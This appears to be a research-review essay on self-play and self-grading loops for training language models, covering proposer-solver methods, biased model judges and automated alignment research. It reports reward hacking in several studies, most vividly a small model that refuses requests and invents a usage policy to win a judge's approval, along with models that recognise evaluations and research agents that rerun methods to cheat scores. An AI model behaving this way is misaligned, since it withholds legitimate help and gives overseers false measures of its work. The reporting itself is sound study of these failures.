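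The proposer earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts the solver gets right, or nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. It earns 0.9 for a problem that the solver gets right once in ten attempts, and 0.1 for one that the solver gets right nine times in ten. The reward therefore favours problems that the solver can solve, but only rarely.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in code. Its average score across programming and mathematics rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people collected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though all its training problems were about programs. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger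 two kept improving.

Much of the ability to write useful problems may have come from the base model. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model only to solve problems, its average score was 1.4 points lower than when they also trained it to propose them. With both roles trained, it scored 46.8%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.2 points from the same method, compared with 4.5 from training on human-collected mathematics problems.

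### R-Zero

For most mathematics questions, no program can produce the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without such a referee. They started with two copies of a base model and told the proposer to write new competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times, and a majority vote supplies the pseudo-label. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

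*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree, 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 when 90% agree, and 0 when they all agree. The reasoning is that the solver learns most when its rewards vary most. If the solver's success rate is *p*, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%.

But *p* measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. Suppose a question asks how many ways six people can sit around a table, without saying whether rotating everyone by one seat counts as a new arrangement. If the solver answers 720 five times and 120 five times, the question earns the full reward, just like a sound question that the solver gets right half the time. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions about images, similarly argues that the reward captures how confused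 the solver is, not whether a problem would make it better at using its tools.

Before training the solver, R-Zero filters 8,000 candidate questions and keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers agree. This removes some of the ambiguous questions, but the seating question would pass. The reward also leads the proposer towards questions on which the vote is less reliable.

Huang and colleagues tracked the effect in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using Google's Gemini to judge the pseudo-labels. Before training, the model averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks. The researchers also tried using a single model for both roles:

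| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Label accuracy was higher with GPT-4o as the judge, but it also fell, from 79% to 69% to 63% over the first three rounds. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that this decline is a fundamental problem for self-evolving models.

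Wrong labels don't fully explain why the scores eventually fell. The larger model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also made the model's output less varied. The gain in the third round is less surprising because other Qwen models have improved even with random rewards.

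Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score only to 45.0%.

### Proof checkers as referees

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) removed the doubt about labels by using formal proofs. The proposer writes *specifications*, mathematical statements of what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver then writes a program in Rust and a proof that it meets the specification. A checker called Verus accepts the program only if the proof holds, so no program that violates its specification gets into the training data. Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, so the researchers trained the solver only on accepted programs and did not penalise it for rejected ones.

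The proposer is prompted rather than trained. It is given 12 earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the current solver succeeds, and told to write a new one at a chosen level. This gives only loose control over difficulty, since the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

The solver was a coding model with 3 billion parameters, and the first 274 specifications came from human-written problems. After training only on its accepted solutions to those, it solved 11.0% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. Adding newly proposed problems raised that score to 25.3%, and raised its score on another set from 11.0% to 16.2%.

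Generating problems over several rounds worked better than generating them all at once. When Wilf and colleagues allowed 1,000 new specifications in total, proposing them in one round gave a score of 21.0% on the original problems, while spreading them over five rounds gave 42.3%. Larger budgets also helped, but with diminishing returns. An eightfold increase, from 4,000 to 32,000 new specifications per round, raised the score from 59.5% to 74.3%.

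The new problems helped only when the solutions were checked. When the researchers skipped the checker and trained on every program the solver wrote, the score on the original problems fell from 65.6% to 31.8%. That is lower than the 34.5% scored by a model trained on checked solutions without any new problems.

Verus can't check whether a problem is worth solving. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it, but writing that program teaches the solver nothing about sorting.

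AlphaProof keeps its practice relevant by starting from a problem that someone already wants solved. It then trains on millions of variants, and the easier ones can lead towards a proof even when every attempt at the original fails. A false variant wastes computation but doesn't corrupt the training, because Lean won't accept a proof of it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry after days of computation. This is strong evidence that a system can generate useful practice for a given goal, but weaker evidence that it can choose its own goals, because people set the original problems.

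### Longer tasks

A proposer may not know which tasks are possible. An agent in a simulated house, for example, can't tell from the first room whether there is a plate in the kitchen. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) therefore had the proposer carry out each task before setting it. The proposer explores, chooses a goal and completes it, while the software saves the state of the environment at the end and at any intermediate points the proposer marks. In one case the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, marked that as a checkpoint, and put the plate back.

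The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only a written description of the task. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the saved final state. Otherwise its reward is the share of checkpoints it reached, so failed attempts can still differ in reward. Partial credit helps on tasks that the solver rarely completes. At a 1% success rate, the solver would need 299 attempts at a task to have a more than 95% chance of completing it at least once. In a simulated set of phone apps, about 22% of attempts earned nothing late in training, compared with 39% without partial credit.

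Liu and colleagues alternated between training the proposer and training the solver for four rounds. They compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written tasks, and also tried self-play followed by human-written tasks:

| Environment | Parameters (billions) | Before training | Self-play | Human tasks | Self-play, then human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 4 | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
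| Science experiments | 4 | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Apps | 30 | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

Self-play worked nearly as well as human-written tasks on the apps. Combining the two gave the best results, though some of that advantage may come from the 200 extra training steps. The researchers also adapted R-Zero by treating the most common final state as correct. This version reached only 24.3% on the household tasks and 47.3% on the apps.

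On the apps, Explorer-Zero was still improving when training ended, but without checkpoints it made little progress after the first 60 steps. Removing the checkpoints changed both the tasks and the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from partial credit alone.

### Narrowing

Proposers tend to settle on a few kinds of problem, because a proposer that finds one formula for earning high rewards has little reason to try another. Their range may be narrow even before training. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 questions each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained using a measure called the Vendi score. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. Giving a model a pool of 175 example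 instructions raised the score to as much as 29.1. Yu and colleagues argue that unguided proposers favour tidy tasks that resemble their pretraining data.

Training can narrow the range further. During Explorer-Zero's training, the share of proposed tasks that involved more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, although the steps within each task came to depend more on one another. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that unguided self-play can lengthen questions by adding story text without any new mathematical conditions.

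The simplest remedy is to penalise repetition. R-Zero groups similarly worded questions in each batch and lowers their reward in proportion to the size of the group. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score was 3.3 points lower. But the method compares wording, so it could miss a problem that has been repeated with a different story.

Varying the examples in the proposer's prompt also helps. When Zhao and colleagues stopped showing the proposer its earlier problems, the average score fell by 3.0 points. Wilf and colleagues found that 45% of proposed specifications were unique when the examples kept changing, compared with 29% when they stayed the same. Explorer-Zero gives the proposer a bonus for using more types of action. Liu and colleagues found that rewarding checkpoints slowed the narrowing but did not stop it.

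Wei and colleagues instead have the proposer target the solver's weaknesses. After each round, a separate model compares a failed solution with one that matched the majority vote and records where the reasoning first diverged. The proposer then writes questions about the most frequent causes of error, such as using an inequality without checking when its two sides can be equal. It stops targeting a cause once the solver's answers to related questions mostly agree. Wei and colleagues also drop any question whose top two answers get similar numbers of votes, which would remove the ambiguous seating question. But both rules rely on agreement, so if the solver makes the same mistake consistently, the method can count it as a mastered skill.

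Other methods bring in outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, which takes passages from a large collection of documents and writes questions whose answers are in the text. The paper's own method, R-Few, gives the proposer a few human-written examples. DARC combines documents with set difficulty levels and a teacher that can see the relevant document. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses self-play to train agents that search for information, and reports that they can match or beat agents trained on human-curated questions.

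Wei and colleagues compared most of these methods on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, taking several of the scores from the paper on DARC. The averages cover nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning:

| Method | What guides the problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 50.0% |
| Absolute Zero | Running Python programs | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | Disagreement among answers | 53.8% |
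| SPICE | Documents | 53.9% |
| R-Few | Human-written examples | 55.1% |
| DARC | Documents and difficulty levels | 56.3% |
| Wei and colleagues' method | Causes of past errors | 57.4% |

Documents alone barely improved on R-Zero here, but SPICE led by 2.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues' method came first without outside problems or documents, though it used a separate 4-billion-parameter model to diagnose errors. Replacing that model with a 235-billion-parameter one added only 0.8 points, so the method doesn't seem to need a much stronger teacher.

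Better problems might delay the point at which a model stops improving, but there is little evidence yet that they let it improve indefinitely. Yu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained repeatedly on its own pseudo-labels improved from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds. Further rounds added little or made it worse. R-Zero's larger model also peaked in the third round. Explorer-Zero had not peaked after four rounds, but that is too few to tell whether it would have peaked later.

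### What "zero data" leaves out

In most of these systems, "zero data" means that people supplied no problems or answers for the self-play stage. But the base model's pretraining data typically include textbooks, exercises and code. R-Zero can prompt its model for a competition problem in number theory because the model was pretrained on similar ones.

Absolute Zero began with one example, a program that returns whatever input it receives. Zhao and colleagues say that the base model could have started without this example, but it still needed to know Python. Its earlier training also affected the result. In mathematics, the coding version of Qwen started 3.6 points behind the general version and finished 0.7 points ahead.

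The environments also contain human work. Explorer-Zero needs no human-written tasks for training, but people built the houses, experiments and apps in which it practises, and decided what counts as the same final state. Propose, Solve, Verify starts from human specifications and relies on a proof checker that people designed. These experiments show that a model can turn existing knowledge into useful practice, but not how much it could learn without that knowledge.

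### Starting from random parameters

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pretrained model with two small networks that start with random parameters. One, the proposer, writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation, and a simulated machine runs them to produce byte sequences. The other, the learner, practises predicting the next byte. Neither network trains on human text, and the problems have no questions or answers in the usual sense.

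Rewarding the proposer for difficulty would fail here for much the same reason as in R-Zero, because random bytes are as hard to predict as possible and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues therefore tried to measure whether a sequence builds on what the learner has been able to learn. Let *g* be the gradient of the learner's prediction error on the sequence, which shows how changing each parameter would affect that error. Let *δ* be the difference between the learner's current parameters and those it had halfway through training so far. The reward is

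*r* = |⟨*g*, *Pδ*⟩|

Here *P* scales each parameter by how strongly the training method currently adjusts it, and the angle brackets measure how closely the two sets of numbers line up. A sequence the learner has mastered has a gradient close to zero. Random noise can have a large gradient, but that gradient is unlikely to line up with the learner's recent progress. Both therefore earn little reward.

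The proposer found programs with recognisable mathematical structure. By round 512, it had found one that generates the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found no such program among 164 million written at random.

To measure transfer, they tested how well the learner predicted web text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code without training on any of them. Its error *L* fell as the computation *C* increased, following the curve

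*L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*^(−*α*)

*E* is the error that would remain no matter how much computation went into self-play, and *α* sets how quickly the rest shrinks as computation increases. For web text, *α* was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 280 times as much. Published values of *α* for models trained directly on text range from about 0.05 to 0.10, so the reducible error fell at least as quickly with self-play.

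That comparison concerns the rate of improvement, not the level reached. Self-play can teach a network patterns common to many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting, but not the spelling of a particular language or the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues therefore expect self-play to leave a larger permanent error than training on real data, and they don't propose it as a replacement.

Random programs in the same language led to much slower improvement than chosen ones. Training on sequences from hand-designed artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

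Self-play also reduced the amount of real data needed in later training. The researchers trained a network with 24 million parameters on real data, starting from either random parameters or those learned through self-play. The network that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million before it stopped improving (35% fewer), and 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million (28% fewer). These figures don't count the computation spent on self-play. By the end of training, most of the difference in prediction error had disappeared.

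Even this experiment used some human data. Cowsik and colleagues never trained on web text or DNA, but they chose settings such as the learning rate by checking performance on both. All their networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the head start would matter for a model thousands of times larger.

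## Where self-grading fails, and attempts to extend it

Most of the training described so far took place in mathematics, programming or simulated environments, where a program can grade the result. Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play and found that they were concentrated in such fields, with few on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In other kinds of work, a model may not know enough to check an answer, the grade may depend on taste, the result may arrive too late to train on, or the check may miss something important.

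### Facts the model lacks

Song and colleagues found that self-grading barely helped on trivia questions, but *The Future of Facts* shows that it might help when a model has only partly learned the facts. The researchers made up 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded statements of each. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, so for a while they could check answers that they couldn't produce. They could do neither with too little training, and after enough training most could do both about equally well, which left little for self-grading to add.

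Frontier models show the same pattern with real events. Asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right, up from 50% without filtering. But the researchers had made up the wrong scores, and the model would probably reject fewer of its own mistakes. More reasoning made little difference to recall or checking.

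Self-grading also fails on facts that change. When the researchers trained the small models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both as correct, because nothing in the training data showed that the old one was now wrong. Frontier models made a similar mistake with the weekly music charts. For a given week and chart position, they were more likely to reject a random top-ten song than one that had held that position a week earlier or later. A model that filtered its own training data could therefore let outdated claims through. Looking facts up would help, but the model would still have to decide which source to trust.

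### Judges that prefer their own work

Essays and advice have no answer key, so a model judging them has to use its own standards, which tend to favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked anonymous answers to medical questions. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, and seven still did so after the researchers removed the scoring criteria. The paper suggests that judges may favour answers that share their style or use the kinds of evidence they prefer.

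Objective criteria don't remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether a program would pass a particular test, and checked the answers against the result of running it. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to approve a failing program of its own as one written by an unrelated model. Developers who tested such a judge only on other models' work would greatly overestimate how well it could grade its own.

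GPT-5 was an extreme case. Most of the 12 judges were no more than about twice as lenient towards themselves, and two showed no such bias on this task. On HealthBench, a medical conversation test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In another experiment, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

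The effect on training depends on the form of the bias. In a closed loop, every answer comes from the same model, so a fixed bonus for its own work would cancel out when the group formula subtracts the mean. But a preference for a particular style would raise the scores of answers with more of that style, so training would make the style more common whether or not it improved the answers.

### Checks that are slow or incomplete

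Some work has a clear result, but obtaining it takes months or requires a laboratory. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run fifty experiments a month. DeepSeek's training graded 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps. If each answer needed an experiment, this laboratory would take about ten months to complete one step. Experiments also use up materials and can damage equipment, whereas a failed program wastes only computation.

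A laboratory can run fewer experiments by testing candidates in simulation first and sending only the best to the instrument. Tan and colleagues expect the first physical improvement loops to appear in automated laboratories, where an instrument can both run an experiment and measure the result. They cite an agent that operated an X-ray instrument and a materials robot and turned what it learned into routines the machines could repeat. This speeds up the work but does not shorten the reactions themselves, which can take a week.

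Other checks are quick but cover only part of what matters. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to merge into a project because it duplicates existing functions or is too tangled to maintain. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If someone accidentally includes contradictory assumptions when translating a theorem into Lean, any conclusion follows from them, so Lean will accept a valid proof that doesn't establish the original theorem.

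Multiple-choice tests have a similar gap, because a model can work backwards from the options. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and that of the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is expected because a model can no longer guess from a list, but the original scores overstated how well the models could derive an answer.

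### Safety and intent

A model's own safety is especially hard to check because the model can behave well during a test for the wrong reasons. *The Future of Facts* reports that recent frontier models sometimes recognise when someone is evaluating them. Such a model could pass a safety test without behaving the same way elsewhere. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still do harm, because the damage may come from a pattern across many examples that each look innocent.

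Self-grading makes this worse if the model can influence the standard. Tan and colleagues point out that a system can raise its score either by getting better or by changing what counts as success, and that more testing inside the loop can't tell the two apart. They propose making the final test and the rule for releasing a new version impossible for the system to edit. This protects the measurement from tampering, but people still have to design a test that measures safety.

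### Is checking the limit, or just where researchers start?

Chen, Wang and Qu rank proof checkers as the most reliable graders, followed by tests, judges and a model's own confidence. The more reliable a grader is, the fewer kinds of task it can handle. The ranking has exceptions, because a program that compares mathematical answers by fixed rules can fail to recognise the same formula written differently. Aggarwal and colleagues examined 168 cases in which such a program disagreed with o3, acting as a judge, and found that o3 was right 94% of the time.

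The ranking also takes the goal as given. A loop can have an accurate grader and make steady progress on a question that is no longer worth answering. Chen, Wang and Qu call this *frame lock-in*. A model can't detect it with the criteria it is already optimising.

Tan and colleagues tried to measure how much checking matters by counting where improvement loops already exist. Their census covers 45 systems published between 2022 and August 2026, which together account for 55 loops. They sorted 22 fields into five classes according to how people check practical work in them:

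| Class | Usual check | Fields | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running tests or matching a known answer | 9 | 41 |
| 2 | Simulation | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Physical experiment | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Expert judgement | 6 | 1 |

The three most checkable classes contain 53 of the 55 loops. When Tan and colleagues updated the census in August 2026, they added 33 loops, all in the first two classes. Eight fields, including economics, history and materials science, still had none.

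From this they conclude that how easily work can be checked, rather than how well models perform, determines where AI can improve itself. They also had model performance scores for 17 of the fields. Among fields with similar scores, those that were harder to check tended to have fewer loops, with a partial correlation of −0.67. Among fields that were equally easy to check, the correlation between performance and the number of loops was +0.45, which was not statistically significant.

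That is weak evidence against the importance of ability. With only 17 fields, a real effect could easily miss statistical significance. The scores are also hard to compare, because those for history, philosophy and economics come from multiple-choice tests of GPT-4o, while the score for software engineering comes from a much newer model repairing real programs. Tan and colleagues also found that models score 35 to 83 points lower on tests closer to a field's actual work than on exam-style tests, so models may be much worse at the work of a historian or an economist than their scores suggest.

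The census also can't show whether loops work less well where checking is hard or researchers just build fewer of them there. Tan and colleagues attribute the pattern to researchers building loops where checking is easy, which would produce the same table even if loops worked just as well elsewhere. They included only systems with a numerical result on a named benchmark, and such benchmarks are easiest to make for checkable work. They also didn't count failed attempts, so a field with no entries could be one where loops failed or one where nobody has tried them.

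The classes describe whole fields, not the graders that individual systems used. One programming system counts in class 1 even though it relied on a rubric, and the only loop in law classifies criminal charges, a narrow task with known answers. Easy checking is also not enough to produce a loop, since engineering design has good simulators but no loops. The census therefore shows where researchers have started, but evidence of a real limit has to come from attempts to train on work that is harder to check.

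### Rubrics and trained judges

A *rubric* breaks quality down into smaller questions, usually with yes-or-no answers. For medical advice, one question might be whether it tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which an answer's length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The judges chose the better answer 36% to 54% of the time without a rubric, no better than chance overall, and 64% to 84% of the time with one. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, from 36% to 75%.

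Rubrics help a judge look past superficial features, but Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference can persist even when the criteria are objective. Someone also has to decide what the rubric should cover. A model can satisfy every item and still write a dull story if the rubric doesn't include dullness.

Another approach is to train a judge to reason before giving its verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a 120-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They trained other models to score well with the smaller judges, and had the large model grade the results. Judges that gave a score immediately led to ordinary reward hacking, in which the judges' scores rose while the large model's fell. Judges that reasoned first produced models that the large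 model also scored highly.

But the high scores came from a trick. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare its refusal appropriate. This fooled the large model, even though the researchers had added instructions to guard against such manipulation. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. In that part, the small model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several frontier models. The trick became clear only from reading the answers. A second judge, even a stronger one, is therefore not enough to confirm that training has worked.

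Aggarwal and colleagues trained their judges on questions with known answers, then used the judges to reward work that is harder or impossible to check. They also trained each judge on answers from the model it would later grade, so it would learn to spot that model's mistakes. These judges worked better than a larger model without such training. The resulting models outperformed ones trained with rule-based checkers or ordinary reward models, both on mathematics and physics and on following open-ended instructions. The mathematics and physics gains are easier to trust than gains measured by a judge's general impression of quality, because o3 compared the final answers with known solutions.

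Expert work can also supply a standard for grading. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that models trained without a reliable checker tend to write fluent but poor text, and tries to learn a reward from expert writing. In one experiment, the learned reward could no longer distinguish the model's text from human text. That could mean the model's writing had become as good as an expert's, or that the learned reward had failed to detect a remaining difference.

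In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model compete at a task that has no ready-made checker. One was meant to write claims that a document didn't support, and the other tried to detect them. The writer got a higher reward when the detector didn't flag its claims, so it learned to write true ones, which the detector correctly left alone. The researchers then rewarded a claim only if it left out the known correct answer or mentioned something absent from the source. The writer responded with trivial answers and refusals, so the researchers had to penalise those too.

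With these safeguards, a small detector matched or beat much larger models on a human-labeled benchmark, which is more convincing than a result that depends on a model judge. But the training also relied on human labels and known answers, so it extended existing ground truth more than it replaced it.

### Self-play on open-ended tasks

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to research questions, summaries, plans and writing. A proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the same article and writes a rubric. The solver sees only the task and has to search for information. Its reward increases with the number of rubric criteria it meets, while the proposer's reward is highest when the solver meets about half of them.

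The article gives the judge an advantage over the solver. A judge that has read the date of an event can check whether the answer includes it, even if the model never learned that date. This partly solves the problem of missing facts, but the loop still depends on articles that people wrote.

Kwan and colleagues trained three models for three rounds and tested them on eight sets of open-ended tasks. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 9,000 selected prompts with rubrics from stronger models. The average scores were:

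| Model | Before training | SCOPE | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini, rather than human graders, scored these results. That matters most for creative writing, where SCOPE's gains were measured on Arena-Hard, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' model had earned misleadingly high scores. Scores on questions with short, known answers also rose, by 7.8 to 13.8 points, which suggests the models got better at finding information. Part of the gain in the first round came from learning the format for making several searches.

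The method depended on two safeguards. The judge was often biased toward long answers, so the solver lost reward if its answer was too long. The judge also rejected tasks that were vague or unrelated to the article. When Kwan and colleagues removed either safeguard from the Qwen3 run, scores rose at first, then fell below the original model's 37.7 in the third round. Without the length penalty, the final score was 32.8. The full version ran for only three rounds, each with 20 steps per role, which is too short to rule out a later collapse.

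Writing the rubric was harder than applying it. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with a model half the size lowered the average score by 2.8 points, while varying the size of the model that applied the rubric changed it by at most 0.7. The smaller writer often left out specific facts, so almost any answer on the right subject could satisfy its criteria. Using a 32-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics added only 0.5 points, so a much better judge did not speed up improvement much here.

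*SARL* (2026) reports a gain from rewarding reasoning that has a particular network structure, without assessing quality or using correct answers or human preferences. Scores on WildBench, a set of real user requests, rose from 29.9 to 40.3. This seems to contradict Chen, Wang and Qu's ranking, which would place such a signal among the weakest. But WildBench also relies on a model judge, and some models have improved even with random rewards, so the structure may have little to do with the gain.

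### From mathematics and code to other work

Developers would need judges less if training on checkable tasks also improved everything else. Such training does transfer between similar tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks with hidden checks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six other benchmarks, including some that ran the model in unfamiliar software. But all six benchmarks tested coding agents, so they don't show whether the model also became better at giving advice.

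*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to open-ended conversation. Copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model were each trained on 5,000 prompts, with different prompts and reward sources. The reward came from either an answer key for mathematics problems or a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and never sees the correct answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length.

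| Training | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

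Training on mathematics clearly improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give a complete answer, because the base model had no prior training as an assistant. Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The model trained only on conversation did about as well in mathematics and programming as the one trained with an answer key, though slightly worse on the hardest competition problems.

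Another model, Qwen2-72B, judged the conversations, so part of the advantage could reflect preferences it shares with the reward model. After Yin and colleagues corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the model trained on conversation still led the one trained with an answer key by 77.0% to 62.8%.

Adding more checkable problems didn't close the gap either. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained from the same base model on 46 times as many prompts with known answers, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

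## Does self-grading carry over to AI research itself?

Improvement is recursive only if the fifth premise is true, that a model trained on checkable tasks also gets better at designing its successor's training, graders and problems. Otherwise each round of training might still produce a better model, but the next round would be no more productive than the last.

Some parts of AI research can be scored quickly. A program can time a piece of code, measure a model's prediction error after a fixed amount of training, or run the model on a benchmark. These tasks meet most of Wei's conditions, and Tan and colleagues found that nearly all existing improvement loops are in fields with checks like these. But researchers also have to choose a problem, guess whether a result from a small model will hold at full scale, and notice when a benchmark no longer measures the right thing. No score for these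 judgments arrives in time to be useful, and it may take months of work to discover a wrong choice. By Amdahl's law, this unscored work limits how much faster research can go, even if AI does the rest instantly.

### Research with a score

Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic can't train models 52 times faster as a result, since its engineers have presumably already tuned the code they use for actual training.

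Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents more of the research process in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten alignment failures, or ways a model can behave badly, such as deceiving users, telling them what they want to hear, or answering disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip before a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

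The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. If it closes 90% on one and nothing on the other, the mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving results on only one benchmark.

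The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

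Picking the best of many attempts also produces false gains. If 150 methods were equally good, and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 times by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The hidden benchmark helps to expose such gains because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another.

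The rules forbade copying a stronger model, and about three-quarters of the agents' methods had the small models learn from their own outputs. But the final scores still came from benchmarks that people had built and checked, which fits the moderate case for self-grading better than the strong one.

An experiment in April had come closer to the strong version. Anthropic ran nine agents in parallel to look for training methods that could match the results of training on ground-truth labels. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap with ground-truth training. This suggests that AI agents can improve the substitutes for ground truth that a closed loop would depend on. But their score measured how close they had come to a model trained on ground truth, so the search itself relied on ground truth.

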